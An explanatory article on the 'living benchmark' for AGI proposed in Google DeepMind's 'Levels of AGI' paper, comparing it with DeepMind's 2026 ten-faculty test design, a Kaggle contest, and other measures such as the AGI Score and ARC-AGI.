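# The "living benchmark" for AGI proposed in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper

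## What the 2023 paper asked for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike one that only plays chess or only translates. Researchers disagree about what would qualify, and therefore about how near the field is to achieving it. They normally compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks work well for a single skill but badly for AGI, because any fixed set of tasks covers only a small part of what people can do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, saying that a specific ability is much easier to measure because one can construct a test around it.

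The following month Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published a scheme for ranking AI systems on the way to AGI. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defined AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The researchers argued that a firm ranking would need a standard test. Because nobody can list every task a general intelligence might do, the test would have to be a "living benchmark" that keeps gaining new tasks through an agreed procedure. They described the properties it should have but did not build it. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a revised version, *Position*, in July 2024, and the authors have amended the text since. Some of the changes affect how the test would work.

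### The grid of levels

"Levels of AGI" begins with nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas. One, from co-author Shane Legg, describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. According to the paper, this definition leaves unclear which tasks and which people he meant. The paper's grid specifies the people but leaves the choice of tasks to the future benchmark.

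The grid has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, given as a percentile, and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance, and has only two values, narrow and general. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the split between narrow and general in 2025.

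| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as placed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small online jobs) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | none |
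| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The preprint called Level 4 "Virtuoso". The current text has "Exceptional", with the same threshold.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few of them. Morris and colleagues therefore put the leading language models of September 2023 at Level 1 (Emerging). Those models wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but were still Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics.

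The authors called all these placements approximate and said that classifying systems without ambiguity would take a standardised benchmark. In the preprint, they said they had based the placements on descriptions in the literature or their own experience of using the systems. This was a loose method. For example, they rated DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But the Expert level requires the 90th percentile among adults who have the skill, which here would mean people who can draw, and they offered no such measurement.

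"Levels of AGI" does not propose the benchmark itself, citing the immense complexity of the work and the need for a wide range of perspectives from several organisations and disciplines. Before writing the tasks, the benchmark's developers would also have to decide which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. Google DeepMind returned to the choice of tasks in 2026, with a test design based on cognitive abilities.

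### Eight requirements

Morris and colleagues scattered their requirements over several pages and did not number them. Put in order, they come to eight.

1. Broad cognitive coverage. The tasks should span language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity, and the authors meant even this list to be incomplete. Physical tasks are not required. Skill with a robot body would add to a system's generality, in their view, but a system could be an AGI without it.

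2. Metacognitive tasks. In psychology metacognition is roughly thinking about one's own thinking. The authors used the word more broadly, so that a metacognitive task is one that tests learning new skills, knowing one's own limits (and so when to ask for help), or modelling other minds, which psychologists call theory of mind. Learning matters because no developer can prepare a system for every use in advance. Knowing one's limits includes calibration, the ability to judge before and after a task how well one will do or has done. The authors conceded that some researchers class theory of mind separately, as social cognition. This three-part list belongs to the revised text; the preprint's section on testing named only the learning of new skills.

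3. Ecological validity. This is how closely a test task resembles real tasks that people value, where the value may be economic, social or artistic. The requirement may rule out measures whose main attraction is that a computer can score them. Morris and colleagues wanted open-ended and interactive tasks as well, which might need qualitative judgement, and they accepted that such tasks are difficult to benchmark.

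4. Capability shown without deployment or a human-like process. A system qualifies by demonstrating that it can do the tasks. It need not have replaced any workers, because legal and social obstacles could prevent that however able the system was. Nor does it have to think as people do, or be conscious.

5. Percentiles against adults who have the skill. The comparison group for English writing, for example, is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Every task therefore needs a human baseline: the scores of a defined group of people on the same task under the same conditions.

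6. Human psychological tests only after vetting. The benchmark might borrow from intelligence testing, but a test made for people may lack construct validity when a machine takes it, meaning that it may no longer measure the ability it is said to measure. The problem is not confined to borrowed tests. Kearns (2026), in a thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the example of a model that does well on a mathematics benchmark and so passes for a good mathematical reasoner, although errors in the answer key or test questions that leaked into its training data can distort the score.

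7. A procedure for generating new tasks and agreeing on them. This is what makes the benchmark living, and the paper has a single sentence on it. The authors did not say who proposes a task, who accepts it, or what happens when the testers disagree.

8. Authors from many organisations and disciplines. Morris and colleagues put this forward as a reason for not writing the benchmark alone. It works as a requirement all the same, since by their own argument a test from one laboratory would lack the perspectives that they thought important.

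The third and fourth requirements are in tension. "Levels of AGI" called for rating a system's potential rather than its deployment, but also for tasks that approximate how the system performs in actual use. It used DALL-E 2 to illustrate the difference, describing it as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures. A tester following both requirements would still have to decide whether to give the system a skilled operator or an ordinary one.

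### How a system gains or loses a level

Under the proposed rule, testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. To show that it has reached the level, they need it to pass a large number of tasks, including ones they have newly added. The system might still fail some test that nobody has tried, but Morris and colleagues argued that after enough probing, any remaining failures would be too specialised or untypical to matter in practice.

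"Levels of AGI" discusses a proposal by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested five tasks for recognising AGI, such as understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. The paper says that failing some of these tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is. This asymmetry arises because it is impossible to list every task.

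In the preprint, Morris and colleagues wrote that failing "several" tasks would be enough to deny a system a level. They dropped that word in the revised text, so on a literal reading, failing one ordinary task could be enough. They also expected a level to require passing a "very high percentage" of tasks, though probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. They declined to name a figure.

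The missing figure can decide the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a benchmark has ten tasks of equal weight, and that a system receives these percentiles against skilled adults:

| Invented task | Percentile | At or above the 50th? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve algebra problems | 93 | yes |
| Repair a small program | 91 | yes |
| Summarise a contract | 88 | yes |
| Write a short essay | 81 | yes |
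| Translate a letter | 76 | yes |
| Plan a trip on a budget | 62 | yes |
| Work out what a character in a story believes | 57 | yes |
| Learn an unfamiliar card game | 41 | no |
| Picture an object from another side | 34 | no |
| Notice an unclear instruction and ask about it | 22 | no |

Suppose a system reaches the 50th percentile on seven of ten tasks and does at least as well as an unskilled person, the standard for Emerging, on all ten. The system is Competent if it must reach the 50th percentile on 70% of tasks, but only Emerging if it must do so on 90%. Both thresholds fit the paper's phrase "most tasks", though 70% is hard to call a very high percentage.

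Now the testers add five tasks. The system passes two, taking the minutes of a long meeting (71st percentile) and editing a poem to a friend's taste (66th). It fails the other three, which are agreeing a delivery date with a stranger (45th), learning a made-up notation from a one-page manual (38th) and picking out its own wrong answers (29th). It has now passed nine of fifteen tasks, or 60%. Under the 70% rule it drops from Competent to Emerging, although the system itself has not changed.

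If the testers had added five tasks that suited the system, it would have passed twelve of fifteen, or 80%, and stayed Competent under the 70% rule. It could even meet the 90% rule by passing twenty new tasks in a row, which would bring it to 27 of 30, or exactly 90%, without any improvement on the three it originally failed. Whoever chooses the new tasks therefore has a lot of influence over the result, so the seventh requirement needs more than one sentence.

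A changing test also makes results from different dates hard to compare. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) makes this point about living datasets in general and calls versioning critical. In the example, "Competent on the ten-task version" and "Emerging on the fifteen-task version" are both true, so a rating of "Competent" tells a reader very little unless the version is given.

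The example also shows a conflict between the two sides of the rule. People can typically ask about an unclear instruction, and this system is poor at doing so. If one such failure is enough to rule out the level, the system was never Competent, however many of the ten tasks it passed. The preprint's "several" reduced this conflict somewhat, but the revised wording sharpens it. A working benchmark would have to state which side takes priority.

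### What the authors left open

Morris and colleagues presented the pass fraction as an open research question. Whether any tasks should be compulsory is also open. They called metacognitive abilities key prerequisites for generality, which suggests that good results on other tasks should not make up for failing metacognitive ones, but they did not make any task compulsory. The system in the invented example fails at learning the card game and at asking for clarification, so if those two tasks were compulsory, it would miss Competent under either pass fraction.

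"Levels of AGI" left open whether the people in the comparison group should work unaided or with their everyday software, which may now itself contain AI. The authors thought the answer could vary from task to task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it should be compared with a person driving a car that has modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. The same logic applied to office work would raise the human baseline each time the tools improved, so a system that did not improve would fall to a lower percentile. The authors did not discuss this consequence.

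Morris and colleagues leaned towards including tests of dangerous abilities, such as deceiving or persuading people or doing advanced biochemistry, but did not settle the question. They reasoned that most of these skills have good uses as well as bad ones, and they proposed running the tests in isolated environments. They also recognised that a public test would give malicious developers something to optimise for. This problem is worse for a living benchmark, because its tasks must be open enough for many organisations to agree on them.

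### Living benchmarks before 2023

The phrase "living benchmark" is older than the AGI paper. *The GEM Benchmark* (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021) used it in February 2021 for a test of systems that generate text, in which harder tasks would replace "solved" ones. Many readers will know the phrase from HELM, a test of language models that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched in November 2022. Morris and colleagues cited HELM as a stock of existing tasks to draw on, not as the source of the phrase.

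GEM's organisers documented how they chose their tasks. Everyone involved could propose datasets, and the group collected 35. The members then discussed criteria and rated in a survey how much they wanted each dataset included. From the 28 responses, they worked out the selection with the greatest total value under their constraints, and ended with eleven datasets. GEM had authors from more than forty institutions, and its process comes close to meeting the seventh and eighth requirements, though only for a first set of tasks in one field.

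*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), an early argument for living benchmarks, recommends them as a cure for "creeping overfitting", in which researchers gradually fit their methods to the quirks of one dataset. It proposes continually adding examples and tasks, retiring old data and correcting wrong labels. The new material can be much like the old and still serve this purpose. Morris and colleagues had a different reason for wanting new tasks. They wanted them because no list of human abilities is ever complete, so their benchmark needs kinds of tasks it does not yet contain.

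HELM was living in a sense somewhere between the two. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) first classified possible scenarios by task, subject area and language, then picked those that were feasible to run. They tested 30 models on 42 scenarios. The classification showed what was missing, such as languages other than English, and they intended to keep adding scenarios, metrics and models. In the launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) asked outside researchers to point out further gaps and contribute scenarios, but set no rule for choosing among the contributions.

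A year after HELM's launch, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter benchmark alongside the original, which it renamed HELM Classic. The new benchmark added medicine, law and translation. It dropped the measurement of calibration because outsiders could no longer get the probabilities needed to compute it from many newer models. Morris and colleagues had cited HELM for calibration in their discussion of metacognition. HELM Lite also ranked models by how often each one beat the others, so a model's score depended on which other models were in the comparison and did not show how a skilled adult would have done.

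Additions to HELM continued for three years after its launch. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) introduced a new leaderboard in December 2025, and a later second version fixed a bug that had left out the passages some questions were about. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available and still accept notable scenarios for the code, but they will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards.

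## DeepMind's 2026 test design and public contest

"Levels of AGI" left it to others to decide which tasks make up generality. In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed an answer in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which splits general intelligence into ten "cognitive faculties" and describes how to measure an AI system against people on each one. Three of its thirteen authors, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, had worked on the 2023 paper. The laboratory also opened a public contest to get some of the tests written, since good ones were especially scarce for five of the faculties.

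### Ten faculties and three stages

The list draws on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in and processing images, sound and text |
| Generation | producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction |
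| Memory | storing and retrieving information, including remembering to do something later |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | planning, holding back impulses, switching strategy |
| Problem solving | finding solutions to problems in a specific domain |
| Social cognition | interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

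The last two are composites that draw on several of the others. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

Their protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad set of tasks covering every faculty. The tasks should meet five requirements:

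- Each task targets a specific ability, so that testers can trace a failure to its source.
- The tasks are held out, meaning that testers keep them private so that models cannot have seen them in training.
- An independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.
- Difficulty for people varies. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others should test the limits of human ability.
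- Structure and format vary, for example between multiple choice and open answers, because the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score.

In the second stage, a large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. To capture a wide range of human ability, Burnell and colleagues say the sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a high-school diploma in the United States. They set this minimum because real situations call for knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

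The third stage turns the results into a cognitive profile, which shows the percentage of people in the sample whom the system outperforms on each faculty. The simplest way to get one score per faculty is to add up the task results. Item response theory, a more robust statistical method, estimates ability from which items a test-taker gets right and how hard those items are. Testers should also report each score's uncertainty, since badly written prompts, tasks that miss their target ability and random variation between runs can all distort the scores.

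Burnell and colleagues describe the profiles of three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. The second is above the median on all ten. The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would want to scrutinize such a result further before drawing conclusions from it. Their illustration of the third case instead shows a system that beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. They note that this would be a stronger test but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

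### How the design compares with the 2023 requirements

| 2023 requirement | 2026 design |
|---|---|
| 1. Broad cognitive coverage | Ten faculties, but creativity is not one of them |
| 2. Metacognitive tasks | Included, as three separate faculties: learning, metacognition and social cognition |
| 3. Ecological validity | Left to separate tests of real workflows |
| 4. Capability shown without deployment or a human-like process | Kept |
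| 5. Percentiles against adults who have the skill | Percentiles against a representative sample of educated adults |
| 6. Human psychological tests only after vetting | No vetting step, though poor construct validity counts as a source of uncertainty |
| 7. A procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks | None |
| 8. Authors from many organisations and disciplines | A framework from one laboratory, which says it is working with academics on the tests |

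The 2026 design adds held-out tasks and independent audits to the 2023 list. These additions address a weakness of the earlier proposal, which did not require private tasks.

The 2023 paper named creativity among the abilities to test. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate it objectively, because judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field. They would instead test some of its components, such as the ability to produce many distinct ideas, which they place under executive functions.

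The two designs differ more sharply on ecological validity. A task that isolates attention has to leave out most of what makes a real job complicated, so the more precisely it identifies a weakness, the less it resembles work that people value. Burnell and colleagues accept this and call separate tests of real workflows "absolutely critical" before deployment. Morris and colleagues wanted realistic tasks in the benchmark itself, whereas under the new design a system could earn an excellent profile without doing anything that resembles real work.

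Changing the comparison group changes what a percentile means. If 1,000 adults take a programming test and only 100 of them can program, a system that outscores the 900 non-programmers and 20 of the programmers has outperformed 92% of the sample. But it has outperformed only 20% of the people who have the skill, and Level 2 (Competent) requires the 50th percentile. The gap should be small for abilities that nearly all adults have, such as paying attention. It could be large for problem solving in specialist fields and for medical or legal knowledge, which the taxonomy places under memory. A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties therefore does not necessarily qualify as Competent AGI, and Burnell and colleagues offer no way to convert a profile into one of the 2023 levels.

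DeepMind's 2026 design settles whether any part of the test should be compulsory, a question that "Levels of AGI" left open. In DeepMind's view, a system that lags behind people on even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence, so all ten faculties are in effect compulsory. The choice of tasks can still affect the score within each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison group the same tools. They acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if it allows web searches, so the designers of each test would have to decide which tools make sense.

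The 2026 design has no counterpart to the seventh requirement, the one that would make the benchmark living. Burnell and colleagues expect to revise the taxonomy as AI systems develop abilities that people lack, but they do not say who may propose a task or who decides whether to accept it. Their insistence on private tasks makes agreement harder, because outside organisations cannot debate tasks they are not allowed to see. An auditor whom all sides trust could help. Later in the year, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

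### A contest to write the tasks

Burnell and colleagues judged that useful benchmarks already existed for problem solving, perception and world knowledge. They saw large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good existing tests were fully public. To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind turned to Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts data science competitions.

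The contest launched with a blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which invited anyone to design tests in five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entries were open from 17 March to 16 April 2026, with results due on 1 June. Entrants could build their tests on Kaggle's new Community Benchmarks platform and try them on a selection of leading models.

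Competitions are a promising source of fresh tasks because their organisers have long had to stop entrants from cheating, and so have practice in keeping answers from leaking. In this contest, however, the entrants wrote the tests instead of taking them, and the organisers wanted the results in the open. Nicholas Kang, who manages Kaggle's benchmarks platform, said in a conference talk during the contest that the results of Kaggle's hackathons would be open source for everybody's benefit (Kang and Aaron, 2026, *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*). Open results conflict with the demand for held-out tasks. If anyone can download a winning test, DeepMind would need to write new private items for it before using it in the way that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

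Kang gave several reasons for involving outsiders. He said that more than ten new AI benchmarks appear every day, and that their leaderboards soon go stale because their creators move on to the next paper. He added that the people who write benchmarks are a small group with limited experience of other work. One Kaggle user, a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years in the job, built a test from his knowledge of safety problems at treatment plants. An AI laboratory would have been unlikely to think of it. Morris and colleagues hoped to get this kind of breadth from many organisations and disciplines.

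He also gave an example of how much a score can depend on the test set-up. Kaggle had published a benchmark with one AI laboratory, and a competitor disliked its own result. The competitor reran the test with compaction, a feature that condenses earlier material so that a model can keep working on a long task, and published a much better score. Kaggle had not used compaction for any of the models. Neither set-up is obviously wrong. Burnell and colleagues propose evaluating whole systems, which arguably means including features that the developer supplies, but including them makes comparisons between systems harder to interpret.

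Kang said that human experts still do much of the judging of entries because AI agents are not very good at assessing innovation and creativity, and that these experts often disagree. The same problem would arise every time someone proposed a task for a living benchmark.

### Turn Bench, a winning entry

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the track prizes for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two creators, explains that the games were designed to have easy rules and a clear winning strategy, so that a player's choices would reveal specific abilities such as planning or changing course.

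In the Farm Games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources and working on a farm, which takes several turns to build but then produces resources by itself. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may need to switch strategy. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

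The Battle Games are a simplified version of a Pokémon battle. Each side has three creatures, and the player must experiment to learn which types are strong against which. In some variants, these relationships reverse mid-game. One model, Qwen3-30B, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but then used more turns rechecking worse ones. It settled on a choice at around turn 13, when the reversal took effect, and did not explore again.

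Each family has four variants, and a full evaluation ran 100 scenarios of each of the eight variants. A game could last more than 20 turns, with paragraphs of reasoning at every turn, which made the cost of running the models a serious constraint. The designers therefore stopped a game as soon as the model had no path to victory. They also awarded an early win in the Farm Games once a model made the right switch, because models that switched correctly almost always won. As a result, part of the score rests on a prediction of how the game would have ended.

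Five people tried the games and found them quite trivial. This is useful evidence that the rules are not too difficult, but a human baseline requires a far larger, representative sample. Very easy games are also a problem in a cognitive profile, because percentiles are only informative when people's scores differ. If everyone in the sample gets full marks, a system that also gets full marks has outperformed nobody, and one that makes a single mistake drops below the whole sample. Games like these would therefore need to be used alongside harder ones.

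The author thinks a good evaluation should either closely match the setting in which people will use the model or give stable results when the prompts and context change, and he acknowledges that Turn Bench does neither. He also worries that scores depend partly on how well the prompt draws out a model's ability. As a diagnostic task, Turn Bench shows particular kinds of bad decisions in detail, but it offers little evidence about how a model would manage a real project.

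### A test of knowing one's limits

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested metacognition in 20 models, using 524 items across six areas. Cacioli added one of its six tasks as part of the contest. In the other five, each model answered a question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the withdrawal rate on right ones. For example, a model that withdraws 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones scores 50% minus 10%, or 40 percentage points. A model that keeps every answer scores zero, regardless of its accuracy.

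The models ranked differently on accuracy than on this kind of self-knowledge. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for choosing which answers to withdraw, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for choosing withdrawals. Cacioli left DeepSeek R1 out of both rankings because it withdrew more than 90% of its answers even though nearly all of them were correct. The results support treating metacognition as a separate faculty, since an ordinary accuracy score would have missed these differences. However, each model was run only once, and the rankings compare models with each other rather than with people.

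The task added for the contest is harder to interpret. A model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and get at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli reads as a failure to adjust its behaviour to its own uncertainty. But under these rules a model with a better than even chance of being right should answer directly, because a hint can never earn more than half. Sonnet 4.6's direct answers may therefore reflect good judgement. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on the task, while Haiku 4.5, which asked for more hints, scored 0.80.

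### What exists by December 2026

As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind has published the framework, and the contest has produced tests for parts of it. DeepMind has not published a test suite covering the ten faculties, a human baseline for such a suite, or a cognitive profile of a real system.

Outside researchers have made some progress on the missing pieces. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, includes results from 69 people. Scores were expected to rise with education, but this small sample showed no clear relationship. The human raters also applied parts of the marking scheme inconsistently. Collecting a baseline thus involves checking the test as well as recruiting enough people to take it.

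The closest thing to a set of real profiles is in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, by Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Cambridge. They profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities, including memory, planning and social understanding. They took questions from existing benchmarks and had a language model rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each ability every question demanded. They then estimated each system's level on each ability from the questions it got right and wrong. They also connected the profiles to real jobs, which DeepMind's design leaves to separate tests, by asking 410 employees in six occupational fields which abilities mattered for their work. But they left the profiling of actual workers for later, and they set the demand levels partly by intuition about how many people could meet them.

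Google DeepMind released a finished test in November 2026, although it serves a different purpose. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, including Burnell, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so that testers can check whether a model is right every time. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The team has published only about a fifth of the questions, which fits the advice to hold tasks out. However, the test's categories are based on failures that people had shared on social media rather than on the ten faculties.

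The test also cannot measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in four tries. This selection does make the test good at exposing unreliable behaviour.

Google DeepMind is now asking the public to look for more such failures. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a second contest alongside the test. The contest lasts three weeks and offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The search could help testers deny a system a level under the "Levels of AGI" rule. To award a level, testers would need a different set of tasks, chosen to represent what people do whether or not current models fail at them.

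## Tests by others that meet part of the specification

Other organisations have built measures that meet parts of the specification in "Levels of AGI". The AGI Score covers a wide range of abilities, the ARC-AGI puzzles and games test learning, GDPval uses real office work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index adds new benchmarks as they appear. None of them can be used to assign an AI system one of the paper's levels.

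### The AGI Score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) aimed for breadth in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI with the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence. The theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that infers underlying abilities from which test scores rise and fall together across people. The resulting list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 counts as an AGI.

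| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems, planning, modelling other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating information briefly | 2 | 4 |
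| Long-term memory storage | learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has five subjects worth 2 points each. The total is a plain sum, so a system can score high despite a serious gap. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing new memories would score 90, although it could not retain anything it learned on the job. Only a score of 100 counts as AGI, so every domain is in effect compulsory, as in DeepMind's 2026 design.

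Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks that anyone can try on a system by hand, rather than publishing a dataset. Testers may add the best evaluations available at the time, so the score becomes outdated more slowly than a fixed test's would. But two testers can choose different questions and reach different totals, and the paper's scheme has no body to decide between them.

The score is the share of the standard set by a well-educated adult that a system meets, so GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that it outperformed 57% of people. The 2023 levels require percentiles, which nobody can derive from this total.

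The tasks are adapted from tests made for people, which Morris and colleagues would allow only after vetting. The evidence for Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the best-validated model of human cognition, also concerns people. A person who remembers a story well will often remember other things well too. A language model may not show the same pattern, so a few memory tasks could be a poor guide to its memory in general.

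The AGI Score does better on the eighth requirement. Its 33 authors list 30 organisations between them. They include Kevin McGrew, a specialist in psychological measurement, and Gary Marcus, who proposed five tasks that "Levels of AGI" had discussed.

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, so that model's 2025 score of 57 is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

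### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI series covers far fewer abilities but tests one of them, learning something new, much more thoroughly. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that matches people's efficiency at learning. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers with enough training data can train a system to be skilled at almost any known task.

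ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker usually sees about three pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none needs language or specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1.

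The human testing also improved. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. This is a weak baseline. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved.

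In late 2025, while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation found that the model referred to the numbers in a grid by the colours ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they could not tell how much it had helped. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones. Keeping the test items private offers little protection if the training puzzles are nearly the same.

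#### Why version 3 uses games

The foundation responded with a new format, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The system plays simple turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, infer how the game works and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Static puzzles test only some of these abilities. The 25 public games are deliberately easier than the 110 private ones and share few of their mechanics, so practicing on the public games should be of limited help.

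An in-house studio makes the games, and its procedure comes closer to meeting the seventh requirement than anything in the other three measures. A developer writes a description, which the team reviews, then builds a prototype and tests it with colleagues and later with the public. The procedure also includes a rule for novelty, under which two games that each need a 100-line solution program, for example, are probably too similar if one program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both. The procedure covers how to generate tasks but not how organisations could agree on them, because the foundation makes the decisions itself.

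The studio tested candidate games on 486 people in San Francisco, who had no instructions and saw each game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

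The score compares the number of moves a system makes on a level with a human baseline, which is the median for the people who finished that level. If four of the ten people finish a level, in 20, 25, 30 and 50 moves, the baseline is 30, because the foundation uses the slower of the middle two when the number of finishers is even. A system that takes 60 moves has an efficiency of one half, which the formula squares to give 25%. Later levels carry more weight, and the total is an average over all the games.

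A system that finishes in 30 moves gets full marks for the level and does better than seven of the ten people (the slowest finisher and the six who did not finish). A full score is therefore fairly good evidence of above-median performance on that level. But ten people are too few to separate the 90th percentile from the 99th, which the higher levels of the 2023 grid would require.

#### Scores and set-ups

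When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra with the Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), under which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

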